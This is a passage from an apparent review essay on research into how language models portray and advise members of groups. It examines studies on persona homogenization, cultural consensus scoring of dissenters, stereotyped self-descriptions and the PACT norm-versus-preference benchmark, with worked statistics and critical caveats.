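They then checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or the outsiders. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons per group for the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, the result for White people mostly disappeared, but the models were still closer to the outsiders in most comparisons for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, women and the youngest adults. When GPT-4 answered about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. The models showed no such pattern when judging whether messages were offensive.

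Each model's answers also varied less than those of real group members, for all four models and on nearly all the measures. When the researchers placed the answers on a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three points. Answers in the voice of a non-binary person repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having others ignore their pronouns. One human participant described himself as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they".

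Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a model for producing likely text. They tried two remedies. Giving the model a name typical of Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" often brought its answers closer to those of actual group members, but names helped less for White Americans. Making word choice more random increased variety, but GPT-4's text became incoherent before its range of opinions matched the participants'. The researchers ran the models in the summer of 2023, so their claim that newer models trained in the same way will have the same problems is a prediction based on the training objective.

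They tested no religious group, so the result may not apply directly to religion. Believers write a great deal about their own religion, but those who do so publicly probably include a disproportionate number of clergy, teachers and converts, along with people who have left and want to explain why. A member who quietly ignores one rule has little reason to write about it as a member of her faith, so a model could be trained on insiders' writing and still not represent members like her.

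Models seem to simulate members of a group more accurately when they have more detail about the person. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which American Democrats and Republicans are known to misjudge each other. For example, each side overestimates how willing the other is to undermine democracy for its own benefit. Models given a list of demographic traits or a short life story reproduced these gaps poorly. When the researchers instead gave them long, invented interviews about one person's upbringing, relationships and beliefs, the distribution of answers moved up to 87 percent closer to that of real respondents. With only a label, a model has to fill in most of those details from what it has read about the group.

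### Whether a group has one view at all

Cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method from 1986, uses the pattern of agreement between people to estimate whether they share one set of answers, what those answers are, and how well each person knows them. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) apply it to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture*.

The method starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. For every pair of people $i$ and $j$, the researcher computes the correlation $A_{ij}$ between their rows. If everyone draws on the same answer key and they differ only in how well they know it, two people will agree to the extent that both know it, so that

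$$A_{ij} \approx c_i c_j$$

where $c_i$ is the "cultural competence" of person $i$. One number per person would then account for nearly all the agreement in the group.

To check this, the researcher breaks the correlations down into separate patterns (eigenvectors), each with a size (its eigenvalue, $\lambda$). The largest pattern explains a share $\lambda_1 / \sum_r \lambda_r$ of the variance. If this share is high and $\lambda_1$ is much larger than $\lambda_2$, the group probably has one key. If two patterns are both large, it may have rival ones. Each person's competence comes from their weight $v_n$ in the first pattern:

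$$c_n = \frac{|v_n|}{Q_{99}}$$

Dividing by $Q_{99}$, the 99th percentile of the weights, makes scores comparable across groups of different sizes. The estimated key is an average of everyone's answers that gives more weight to those of more competent people.

Pothugunta and Lalor divided questions from the World Values Survey into 12 subjects. They asked ten models, using six wordings of the prompt, how someone from each of ten countries would answer, and compared the models' consensus with that of the human respondents. On religious values, the two matched on all questions in five ethnically diverse countries and on 80 percent in five more homogeneous ones. But the main pattern of answers explained 17 to 18 percentage points more of the variance among the models than among people. So the models mostly identified the prevailing religious view and exaggerated how widely people share it.

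The models agreed with each other more than people did on ten of the 12 subjects in the diverse countries and on eight in the others. On ethical values and norms, however, they agreed with each other less than people did, and their consensus matched the human one on only 34 percent of questions in the diverse countries and 50 percent in the others. Some of the models' greater agreement probably comes from the prompt, because sixty guesses about how "someone from Peru" would answer ought to be more alike than sixty Peruvians' own answers.

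For dissenters, the theory's weak point is the word "competence". Imagine a community with eight rules, four that require something and four that forbid something. Eight members answer every question about the rules as the community expects. A ninth rejects all eight rules. A tenth knows the rules perfectly but rejects two of each kind. An eleventh is a newcomer who guesses and gets two of each kind wrong, though not the same four. The formula gives them the following scores based on their answers.

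| Person | Answers that differ from the key | Correlation with a conforming member | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming member | 0 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Reformer who rejects half the rules | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomer who guesses | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebel who rejects every rule | 8 of 8 | −1 | 1 |

The reformer gets the same score as a newcomer who knows nothing about the community. The rebel gets the maximum score because the formula drops the minus sign, so his reversed answers count as much towards the answer key as a conforming member's. Keeping the sign would identify the rebel, but the reformer and the newcomer would still have the same score.

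The method can detect a faction but not a lone dissenter. If three reformers rejected the same four rules, their answers would agree with each other and raise the second eigenvalue to 3, whereas three newcomers guessing separately would leave it near 1. A faction whose members hide their views from an interviewer may also go undetected.

Competence makes more sense for questions that members can get right or wrong, such as what a family serves at a funeral. Most World Values Survey questions are about respondents' own opinions and lives, such as whether their family has gone without food or medicine in the past year. Under the formula above, a German respondent whose family went hungry could score as less competent in German culture than one whose family had enough to eat. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a higher score means closer agreement with the majority, not better knowledge.

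A researcher could separate ignorance from dissent by asking respondents what most members think of each rule and what they think of it themselves. A reformer would describe the majority view correctly but disagree with it, while a newcomer would often get the majority view wrong. Datasets for AI assistants could include both questions.

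## How group labels pull answers towards an average member

A system that associates a view with a group can apply that view to a user it labels as a member. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured how this affects models' guesses about real people. They took 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, whose answers were already on record, and asked seven models 55 of the survey's questions, five on each of 11 subjects.

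The models answered under three conditions. With no profile, a model answered from its "general perspective". With a demographic profile, it first received a list of the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status, and an instruction to tailor its answer to this user. In the dialogue condition, a chat about careers or investments replaced the list. GPT-5 wrote the user's side of each chat from the profile, so a 57-year-old clerk would mention his age and schooling while asking which courses would raise his pay.

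### Measuring the pull

Let $h_u$ be the list of answers that person $u$ gave in the survey, and $m_u$ the list that the model gave for that person. Value alignment accuracy is the average correlation between the two lists over all $N$ people:

$$\text{VAA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u r(m_u, h_u)$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that gives everyone the same answers can still score well, because people agree about a lot.

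The other measures use the group centroid $c_g$, the median answer to each question among the respondents in group $g$, such as those with a university degree. The homogenization rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the centroid than the person's own answers:

$$\text{HR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert m_u - c_g\rVert < \lVert h_u - c_g\rVert\big]$$

Centroid pull is the average difference between the same two distances, and is negative when the model's answers are closer to the centroid. The variance ratio compares how much answers vary within a group:

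$$\text{CP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \big(\lVert m_u - c_g\rVert - \lVert h_u - c_g\rVert\big), \qquad \text{VR} = \frac{\text{sd}(m \text{ in } g)}{\text{sd}(h \text{ in } g)}$$

Suppose a survey has two questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The group's centroid is (2, 3), one member answers (8, 3), and the model guesses (3, 3) for her. Her distance from the centroid is $\sqrt{(8-2)^2 + (3-3)^2} = 6$, and the distance of the model's guess is 1. She counts as homogenized and adds 1 − 6 = −5 to the sum behind centroid pull. If the first question asks how justifiable homosexuality is, the model has guessed that she finds it mostly unjustifiable, when she finds it largely justifiable.

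The homogenization rate doesn't measure how far the model's guess is from the person's own answers. If the model had guessed (9, 9), she would not count as homogenized, because that guess is 9.2 from the centroid. But (9, 9) is further from her answers than (3, 3) is, at 6.1 compared with 5. So a model can lower its homogenization rate by making different mistakes.

### What profiles and dialogues did

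The table gives accuracy under each condition and the percentage of people homogenized, averaged over the six attributes.

| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career chat | Accuracy, investment chat | Homogenized, profile | Homogenized, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 | 0.552 | 55.3 | 43.8 |
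| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 | 0.577 | 69.4 | 46.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 0.532 | 79.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 | 0.574 | 80.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 83.2 | 71.7 |

Profiles raised accuracy in five of the seven models, and those five homogenized between 55.3 and 83.2 percent of people. The human baseline is about 50 percent, which Zhong and colleagues calculated by checking how often another member's answers were closer to the centroid than the person's own. With profiles, the variance ratio was below 0.75 in every model except QwQ, where it was 1.04.

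Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles make models more accurate by compressing people into group prototypes, and that the models learn nothing about individuals. Their best evidence comes from Qwen2.5 7B. Profiles made its guesses less accurate, yet it still homogenized 69.4 percent of people, so it can't have been moving towards the average only where this improved its accuracy.

A high homogenization rate could also mean that a model moves everyone towards the middle of the whole sample, whatever their group. To check this, the researchers used a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels among the 1,000 people, so that "university degree" marked a random set of them, and recomputed the rate. They did this 10,000 times for each model and attribute. Random groups all have roughly the same centroid, so if the real groups didn't matter, the real rate would be similar to the shuffled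 ones. For the five models that were more accurate with profiles, the real rate exceeded at least 95 percent of the shuffled rates for all six attributes.

So these models do pull people towards their own groups, but the test is weak evidence of how strongly. GPT-5.1's rate was 80.8 percent, on average 5.4 standard deviations above the shuffled mean. If the shuffled rates varied about as much as a percentage in a random sample of 1,000 people, one standard deviation would be roughly 1.2 points, and random groups would have given a rate of about 74 percent. On this rough estimate, only about seven points of the excess over 50 percent depend on the person's group, and the rest is a pull towards the middle of the whole sample. Both pulls misjudge dissenters, but only the smaller, group-based one is stereotyping.

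### When the average is the best guess

A model given only demographics can't distinguish between two people with the same profile. Except for random variation, it has to give both the same answers, even if one accepts every norm of their community and the other rejects most of them.

Suppose ten people share a profile. On a ten-point question, nine of them answer 2 and one answers 8. A system that guesses 2 for everyone is off by 6 points in total, all of them on the dissenter. If it instead drew each guess at random from the ten answers, it would reproduce the group's variety, but its expected total error would rise to 10.8 points. It would misjudge some of the nine, and the dissenter's expected error would fall only from 6 to 5.4.

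The human baseline is like the second system. If answers to a question have variance $\sigma^2$ within a group, guessing the mean gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$, while copying a random member gives $2\sigma^2$. Copying a random member would score about 50 percent on homogenization, and always guessing the mean would score nearly 100 percent, even though the mean is usually a much better guess. When statisticians know little about a person, they deliberately pull their estimates towards the group average, a method called shrinkage.

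The variance ratio has the same problem. If a profile accounts for a share $R^2$ of the variance in a group's answers, the best possible predictor has a ratio of $\sqrt{R^2}$, which is 0.32 when the profile accounts for 10 percent. GPT-5.1's ratio was 0.55, which would be ideal if the profile accounted for about 30 percent. Demographics rarely explain that much of people's values, so GPT-5.1's answers probably varied more than the profile justified.

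### Why dialogue lowered the rate

Homogenization fell in all seven models when a chat replaced the profile, and in GPT-5.1 it fell from 80.8 to 32.4 percent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact label makes a model retrieve a group prototype, while a conversation surrounds the same facts with details about an individual. There is some support for this in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*. When only a name hinted at a person's generation, Llama 3.1 70B mostly made people of every age liberal. When the prompt said "Baby Boomer", it made all 50 of them conservative. (The names may also have been too weak a hint.)

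However, GPT-5 invented the details in the chats. According to the paper, it worked from each respondent's demographics and not their survey answers, so it couldn't include the real clerk's values. The paper's one example does name his country, where the profile gave only his continent. Apart from details like that, a model that moved away from the centroid after reading such a chat could get closer to the real person only by luck.

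The accuracy figures fit this. GPT-5.1 scored 0.539 after the career chats and 0.574 after the investment chats, both lower than the 0.584 it scored with no information about the person. DeepSeek-V3, which had the next largest fall in homogenization, also scored lower than it did with no information. The instructions also differed between conditions, since the dialogue prompt told the model to adopt the user's perspective and the profile prompt told it to personalize its response.

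The other measures also don't show that dialogue restored individuality. The variance ratio went down in six of the seven models, and centroid pull became stronger in five. DeepSeek-V3's answers were on average 8.6 points closer to the centroid than people's own, although it homogenized only 40 percent of people. Its answers for those 40 percent would have to be more than 21 points closer on average, and the paper doesn't explain how this happened.

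Zhong and colleagues also shortened the career chats to see how the length of the conversation affected the results. GPT-5.1 homogenized 80.5 percent of people after three turns and 23.6 percent after five. The invented user wrote only about 80 words in those two extra turns, which seems too little to give the model a detailed picture of someone.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the four models they tested gave answers further from the centroid than they had with a profile. The real conversations are better evidence, because real users may reveal something about themselves. But the researchers measured only the distance to the centroid, so the result doesn't show that the answers came closer to what those users thought.

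In a final test, they expanded the profile with statements based on the person's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. They take this as a warning about assistants with memory, since such statements may work as further group labels. But they don't report accuracy for this test, so it's unclear whether the statements made the guesses better or worse.

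### What counts as a fault

Guessing the average is defensible only if a model has the average right. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey, no model beat the table. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the table matched 39 percent of people's answers, while the best model matched 25 percent when it had to give a single answer. The table had an advantage because the researchers built it from the other half of the same survey. Even so, the models often pulled answers towards an average that wasn't the group's.

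*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found a similar problem with model-generated personas of Korean citizens. On average, the share of personas choosing an option differed by 29 percentage points from the share in the matching human group. Errors of this size affect typical members as well as dissenters.

Models also exaggerate how much groups differ. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers a group label explains. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5 percent of the variation among Americans and up to 67 percent in the models' answers.

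Part of this comes from asking for a single answer. If 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another agree with a statement, the best single guess is "agree" for everyone in the first group and "disagree" for everyone in the second, which turns a small difference into a total one. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked the models for the probability of each answer, which allows for uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still exaggerated the differences between groups. In the median case, group labels explained about 10 percentage points more of the variation in its answers than in people's. This is an error even for a system that knows only demographics, and it was larger in Sonnet than in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

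Models can also link a person's opinions on separate subjects too closely. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models answered as American survey respondents, given each person's demographics, party and ideology. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real people, and opinions on separate subjects were too strongly correlated. Rescaling the answers within each party removed the excess gap between Democrats and Republicans, but most of the excess correlation between opinions remained. A model that linked religious opinions this closely would misjudge a Catholic who goes to Mass and uses contraception.

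Narrow answers are a more serious fault when researchers use models to simulate a whole population, because the answers should then vary as people's do. Two Korean personas with the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real respondents. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) found that several simulation methods gave answers to World Values Survey questions that clustered on a few options. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), even the more varied personas' answers had at most about three quarters of the variance of human answers. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people. The twins' answers varied less than the people's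 on 154 of 164 outcomes, and correlated with the answers of the people they imitated at only about 0.2.

An assistant advising one person doesn't have to reproduce the range of views in a population, but it should drop its guess about that person when they contradict it. The next section examines this.

The six attributes in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues did not include religion or sexual orientation, and neither did the profiles used by Chen and colleagues. The pull towards the average member could well be stronger for religion on questions such as sexual morality, where the average may be a better guess for most members but further from what dissenters believe.

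### Stereotyped self-descriptions

Survey answers show which option a model picks for a group member but not how it would describe one. For *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), Lutz, Sen and colleagues had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles as people from 15 groups defined by ethnicity and gender. They then looked for marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in those of white or male personas.

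For Middle Eastern men, the most frequent marked words included "hospitality", "faith" and "muslim", and for Middle Eastern women they included "faith" and "traditions". The prompts mentioned only ethnicity and gender, so the models added the religion themselves. A model given only those two details could therefore describe a man who had left Islam as Muslim. Texts for non-binary personas had the most marked words and varied least.

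The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. Lutz and colleagues compared nine types of prompt, combining three ways of assigning the role with three ways of signalling the group. They assigned the role by telling the model "You are a Hispanic woman", telling it to think of one, or presenting her details as an interview. They signalled the group by stating it in plain words, listing it under headings such as "gender", or only implying it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Interviews and names produced the fewest marked words in all five models. When they told OLMo 2 32B in English to think of a person explicitly described as Hispanic, 99 percent of the self-descriptions were not in English, but almost all were in English when they used a name instead.

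Names may reduce stereotyping partly because models don't always link a name to the intended group. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to write about people living in France, so the text avoided one stereotype only because it described someone else. The evidence for the interview format is stronger. In the model that best matched real opinion, this format brought survey answers somewhat closer to those of actual group members when the prompt stated the group, while names made no visible difference.

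Lutz and colleagues had no self-descriptions by real people to compare with. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about their character, values and daily lives. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing people with matching demographics. The prompts had four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile that also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

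People of every race wrote mostly about work, family and the things they liked, while the chatbot personas wrote about "heritage", "resilience" and "community". Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a chatbot that brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care when playing a 50-year-old African American woman. Real people might mention one or two of these, but few would mention them all.

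On a measure of how much the texts differed, people's texts scored 1.910 and those of personas with full profiles scored 1.713. When the model was given only a race, the texts of White personas scored 1.684 and those of Asian personas 1.110, although the Asian participants' own texts were almost as varied as the White participants'. More detail therefore helped, but when a model had only the label, it lost much more of the variety among minorities.

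The models also missed a difference among the human participants. Hispanic participants used "lord" and "god" more often than White participants did, while the words that set the Hispanic personas apart were "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz". Only 21 participants were Hispanic, so this may not hold more widely. The personas' tone was also more positive than people's, which makes the stereotypes easy to overlook.

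The comparison is somewhat unfair because telling a model "You are a 32-year-old Black woman" before asking it to describe itself makes race seem like the point, whereas the human participants knew only that the study was about how people express their identities. This can't fully explain the models' focus on race, which remained the main theme even when the prompt also gave an occupation and a relationship status.

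### Playing a group member and answering one

When a model plays a 50-year-old woman, it has to invent a life and opinions for her. An assistant answering such a woman has her question to work from, and can often help without any idea of what she believes. For example, if a clerk asks which course would raise his pay, the assistant can tell him about courses without knowing his views on elections.

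Zhong and colleagues told the model it was a chatbot responding to a user, but every question required a number, so it still had to guess. This could produce strange results. One question asked how much confidence the clerk, who lived in Serbia, had in elections. Given his profile, Llama 3.1 8B chose a middling option because it had too little information about him. After the investment chat, it chose the option for "a great deal", but its explanation gave the answer as "none at all".

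Persona studies show what a model associates with a label, but not how often those associations affect ordinary advice. The miso soup experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues suggests that some do. They are harder to notice in advice than in personas, where anyone can count the mentions of heritage. If an assistant tells a Catholic woman about fertile days and leaves out the pill, its answer may contain no stereotyped words.

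A persona also has no one to contradict it, whereas a user can tell an assistant that its guess is wrong.

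## When a user's stated view conflicts with a group norm

A user's statement that they disagree with their community is better evidence about them than any group label. In some studies of how models use such evidence, a model must say whether a person should follow a norm they would rather not follow. In others, the model speaks as someone whose opinion is unusual for their group.

### A norm and a preference in one scenario

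*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces a test called PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off). Each scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country sets the local norm. In one, the actor is at a meal in India and would prefer to eat while the food is hot, but guests there often wait for the host to begin. In another, a woman about to go out with a family in Afghanistan would rather wear a loose scarf than a hijab that covers her hair.

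PACT took its norms from NormAd-ETI, a collection of etiquette stories from 75 countries, and CultureAtlas, a collection of statements about customs in 149 countries, based on Wikipedia. For each norm, the researchers had GPT-4o write a conflicting preference based on convenience, habit or personal values. Four annotators checked a sample and found 96 percent of the items clear and plausible, but nobody knows how many people in those countries hold these preferences, or what reasons they would give.

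The researchers then varied the age and gender of both people and made the actor come from the receiver's country, a nearby one or a distant one. This turned 6,640 scenarios into 318,720 versions, which they combined with three configurations of what the two people want:

- The actor wants to break the norm, and the receiver wants it kept.
- The actor would follow the norm, but the receiver would rather ignore it.
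- Both would rather ignore it.

A dissenter among relatives who keep the norm is in the actor's position in the first configuration.

The model had to follow the culture if the expectation "should take priority" or allow the preference if it was "acceptable", and justify its choice in one sentence. "Acceptable" is a low standard, since a model can find it acceptable to start eating early without recommending it.

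In a real conversation, an assistant could also suggest asking the host whether to begin, but PACT offers no compromise option. *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) shows how much a missing option can matter. In the study, three recent models labeled Nepali YouTube comments by their stance on migration and the motive behind it. When the models had to label every comment, they agreed with each other on labels even for the 39 percent of sampled comments in which native speakers found no stance. When the models could answer that a comment expressed no stance, they did so for most of these comments.

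### How often the preference won

The table shows how often each model in PACT allowed the preference, in percent.

| Model | CultureAtlas scenarios | NormAd-ETI scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.2 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Mistral chose the norm almost every time, even when neither person wanted to follow it. Llama and GPT were the most permissive, but they also chose the norm more than half the time in these figures. The order of the other three models depends on the collection. The percentages also vary widely between the paper's analyses, and one puts Llama at 74 percent. The contrast between Mistral and the two permissive models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

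Telling a model that it was an expert in balancing cultural norms and personal preferences changed the rate by about one percentage point in five of the models and raised DeepSeek's by nearly eight. Training had larger effects. Borah and colleagues compared the open models with their base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. This training made Llama much more permissive but made Mistral and DeepSeek follow norms more often.

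The models' answers also depended heavily on what the other person wanted. The researchers repeated part of the test with larger open models, of 24 to 70 billion parameters. On average, these models allowed the preference in 26.2 percent of cases when both people wanted to ignore the norm, 8.7 percent when only the receiver did, and 1.9 percent when only the actor did. The small Llama allowed the preference more often, but on the etiquette scenarios its rate also fell, from 75 percent when both people wanted to ignore the norm to 35 percent when only the actor did.

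This is partly reasonable, because a host's wishes should count for something when they are hosting. But an assistant that sides with dissenters only when their families do can't help the man at his sister's wedding, whose family disagrees with him.

The strength of a preference made almost no difference to how often models allowed it. They allowed 24.4 percent of low-stakes preferences, such as using whichever hand is free, and 23.5 percent of strong ones, about matters such as health, diet, safety and privacy. They allowed 25.0 percent of the rest, which were mostly about taste, habit or manner.

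"Strength" here means what is at stake, judged from keywords, not how firmly the person insists. The researchers did not test whether a model defers to someone who writes that they will not do something under any circumstances. Strong preferences may also have conflicted more often with norms that models treat as binding, such as those about ritual or family duty, which could hide a real effect. When Borah and colleagues sorted the preferences by subject instead, the rates differed more, from 18.5 percent for comfort and habit to 29.9 percent for taste, style and identity.

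### Less latitude for insiders

Borah and colleagues found that country shifted the models' choices by an average of 7.8 percent, compared with 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender. Models were more permissive in scenarios set in Western and Latin American countries, and less so in most of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Llama allowed preferences most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

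This doesn't prove that the models hold Pakistanis to a stricter standard than Australians, because the scenarios differ between countries. Tipping is less serious than covering one's hair, so a model will look stricter about a country whose scenarios mostly concern religion and ritual, even if the country's name has no effect on the model's answers.

Comparing actors from different countries avoids this problem because only the actor's home country changes. Models allowed the preference in 12.2 percent of cases when the actor came from the country where the scenario was set, and in up to 16.7 percent when the actor was a foreigner. The gap is small compared with the differences between models, but it disadvantages insiders.

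Borah and colleagues suggest that, in models' responses, people are expected to know the norms of their own country and therefore to follow them. But a dissenter can know a norm and still reject it. The woman who wants her mosque to admit women to its board knows the rule against it better than most members who accept it. Yet if the pattern in PACT carries over to advice, she would get more support for her view by presenting herself as a visitor. Tailoring answers to a user's culture could make this worse, because it starts by establishing which group the user belongs to.

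One could defend the models by noting that insiders do face worse consequences for breaking a norm. A family will forgive a foreign guest who keeps her shoes on, and she goes home afterwards anyway, but they will remind their own daughter of it for years. An assistant that pointed this out would be giving useful advice.

But some of the justifications in the paper concern duty rather than consequences. In a scenario about offering things with the right hand in Iran, one model's answer was that an older Iranian man should follow the custom because people like him are expected to, while a younger man could use his left hand because that was more comfortable and natural. Neither explanation mentions what would happen to a man who used the wrong hand.

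PACT doesn't vary the actor's religion or sexual orientation, so it can't show whether describing the woman in Afghanistan as a Muslim would further reduce her latitude. Most of its norms also concern etiquette, which is very different from advice on sexuality or leaving a religion.

### What people in five countries chose

Since either choice in a PACT scenario can be reasonable, Borah and colleagues also recruited 200 participants online in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and showed each of them seven of 63 etiquette scenarios. Participants said what they would do as the actor and what they thought most people would consider appropriate. In cultural consensus theory, the answers to these two questions would distinguish a reformer from an ignorant newcomer.

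The study collected 4,098 valid judgments. (Two answers on seven scenarios from 200 people would make only 2,800, so the total may include the participants' ratings of how important the norm and the preference were.)

The table groups the answers by where the scenario took place. Agreement is the share of participants who chose the more common answer.

| Setting | Would follow the norm (%) | Say most people expect it (%) | Agreement (%) |
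|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66.0 | 69.3 | 80–81 |
| A nearby country | 74.5 | 77.7 | 89–91 |
| A distant country | 79.3 | 73.9 | 88–89 |

People disagreed most about their own countries. They were also most willing to break a norm at home, where 34 percent would have done so, compared with 21 percent in a distant country. The models showed the opposite pattern, allowing locals the least freedom to break norms. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose their own actions while the models judged someone else's, and people may be more lenient with themselves than with others.

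Lower agreement at home fits older psychological research, in which people saw more variety in their own group than in others. Another, simpler reason may be that the instructions told participants that one option followed the local expectation, and someone who has never been to Nepal has little reason to doubt it.

The agreement figures are probably too high. Results for single scenarios, such as 66.7 or 83.3 percent, suggest groups of about six people, and small groups show a lot of agreement by chance. Five people answering by coin toss would average 69 percent agreement. Chance agreement inflates all three rows, so it doesn't explain why agreement was lowest at home unless the groups there were larger.

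In a scenario about hospitality in Brazil, a host offers coffee to a guest who wants to avoid caffeine late in the day. Among the Brazilians who answered, 80 percent said that most people would consider it appropriate to accept, but only 20 percent would have accepted themselves. An assistant that relied only on the first figure would describe the norm correctly but misjudge what most of these people would do.

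Across all scenarios, the difference between the two questions was largest in Brazil, where participants chose the preference 42 percent of the time when answering for themselves and 30 percent of the time when judging what most people would find appropriate. South Africans and Americans showed the opposite pattern, choosing the preference somewhat less often for themselves. This doesn't fit the usual distinction between individualist and collectivist countries, since Americans score much higher on individualism than Brazilians.

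Borah and colleagues then gave the models the same survey. Llama, GPT and Qwen chose the norm more often than people did, including the two that had seemed permissive compared with Mistral. In one scenario, a friend at a Brazilian market waves the actor ahead in the queue. Between 83 and 100 percent of participants, depending on the group, would have kept their place, but the models chose to do so at most 20 percent of the time. OLMo chose preferences too often, though its answers depended heavily on how the options were laid out. When asked what it would do itself, it followed the norm 42 percent of the time if that option came first and 88 percent if it came second.

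Giving a model a participant's country, age and gender did not reliably bring its answers closer to people's. The average gap between DeepSeek's rate of following norms and the human rate grew from 9.2 to 12.8 percentage points, while Qwen's shrank from 18.8 to 14.6.

The last comparison was between human and model uncertainty, and tested whether models vary their answers on the scenarios that divide people. If a share $h_i$ of people follow the norm in scenario $i$, and a model does so in a share $m_i$ of its answers, their levels of agreement are

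$$u_i = \max(h_i, 1-h_i), \qquad v_i = \max(m_i, 1-m_i)$$

The researchers had each model answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, and calculated the correlation between $u_i$ and $v_i$ across scenarios. For example, participants split evenly on whether a guest at a shared meal in Nepal should wait for the host to serve, so $u_i$ is 0.5. If a model answers "wait" for 19 of 20 personas, $v_i$ is 0.95.

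The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4 mini. The true match may be somewhat closer, because chance variation in small groups of participants would lower this figure even for a good model. But the models' answers also varied little in absolute terms. On average, 91 percent of a model's answers to a scenario agreed when it said what it would do itself, and 96 percent agreed when it said what most people would consider appropriate. A model like this gives a user few clues about which norms her neighbours quietly ignore, which a dissenter may want to know.

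### Personas with an unusual opinion

PACT tests whether a model lets someone act on a dissenting view, while earlier research tested whether a model can express such a view at all when it knows the person's group. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) introduced the term "incongruous persona" for a described person who holds a view that is less common in their group, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. In a Pew survey that the paper analyses, 44.5 percent of American liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

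The researchers built personas from 60 views on politics, race and gender in Pew surveys. They paired each view with a group whose members are more likely to hold it and a group whose members are less likely to, and also used each view without a group. Seven models wrote 50 statements for every persona, about 105,000 in total, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned view or its opposite. Its judgments closely matched those of human judges on a sample of 1,200.

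The table gives the percentage of statements that supported the assigned view, averaged over the seven models.

| Subject | View alone | View with a typical group | View with an untypical group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The paper's main result is the average gap of 9.7 percentage points between the last two columns. The comparison with the view alone may matter more to dissenters. Adding a group that typically holds the view hardly changed the success rate, while adding one that typically doesn't lowered it by up to 16 points. The prompt stated the same view in both cases, but the models failed to reflect it more often when the group label suggested the opposite view.

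Still, even on politics, three quarters of the statements supported the assigned view over the stereotype. The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-3.5 and are now very old. GPT-3.5 did best and had almost no gap on race or gender, although on politics it fell from 100 to 83.5 percent. Its statements were the least varied. Writing one sentence in favour of a given opinion is easy, but an assistant has to remember the opinion through a long conversation in which it may never come up again.

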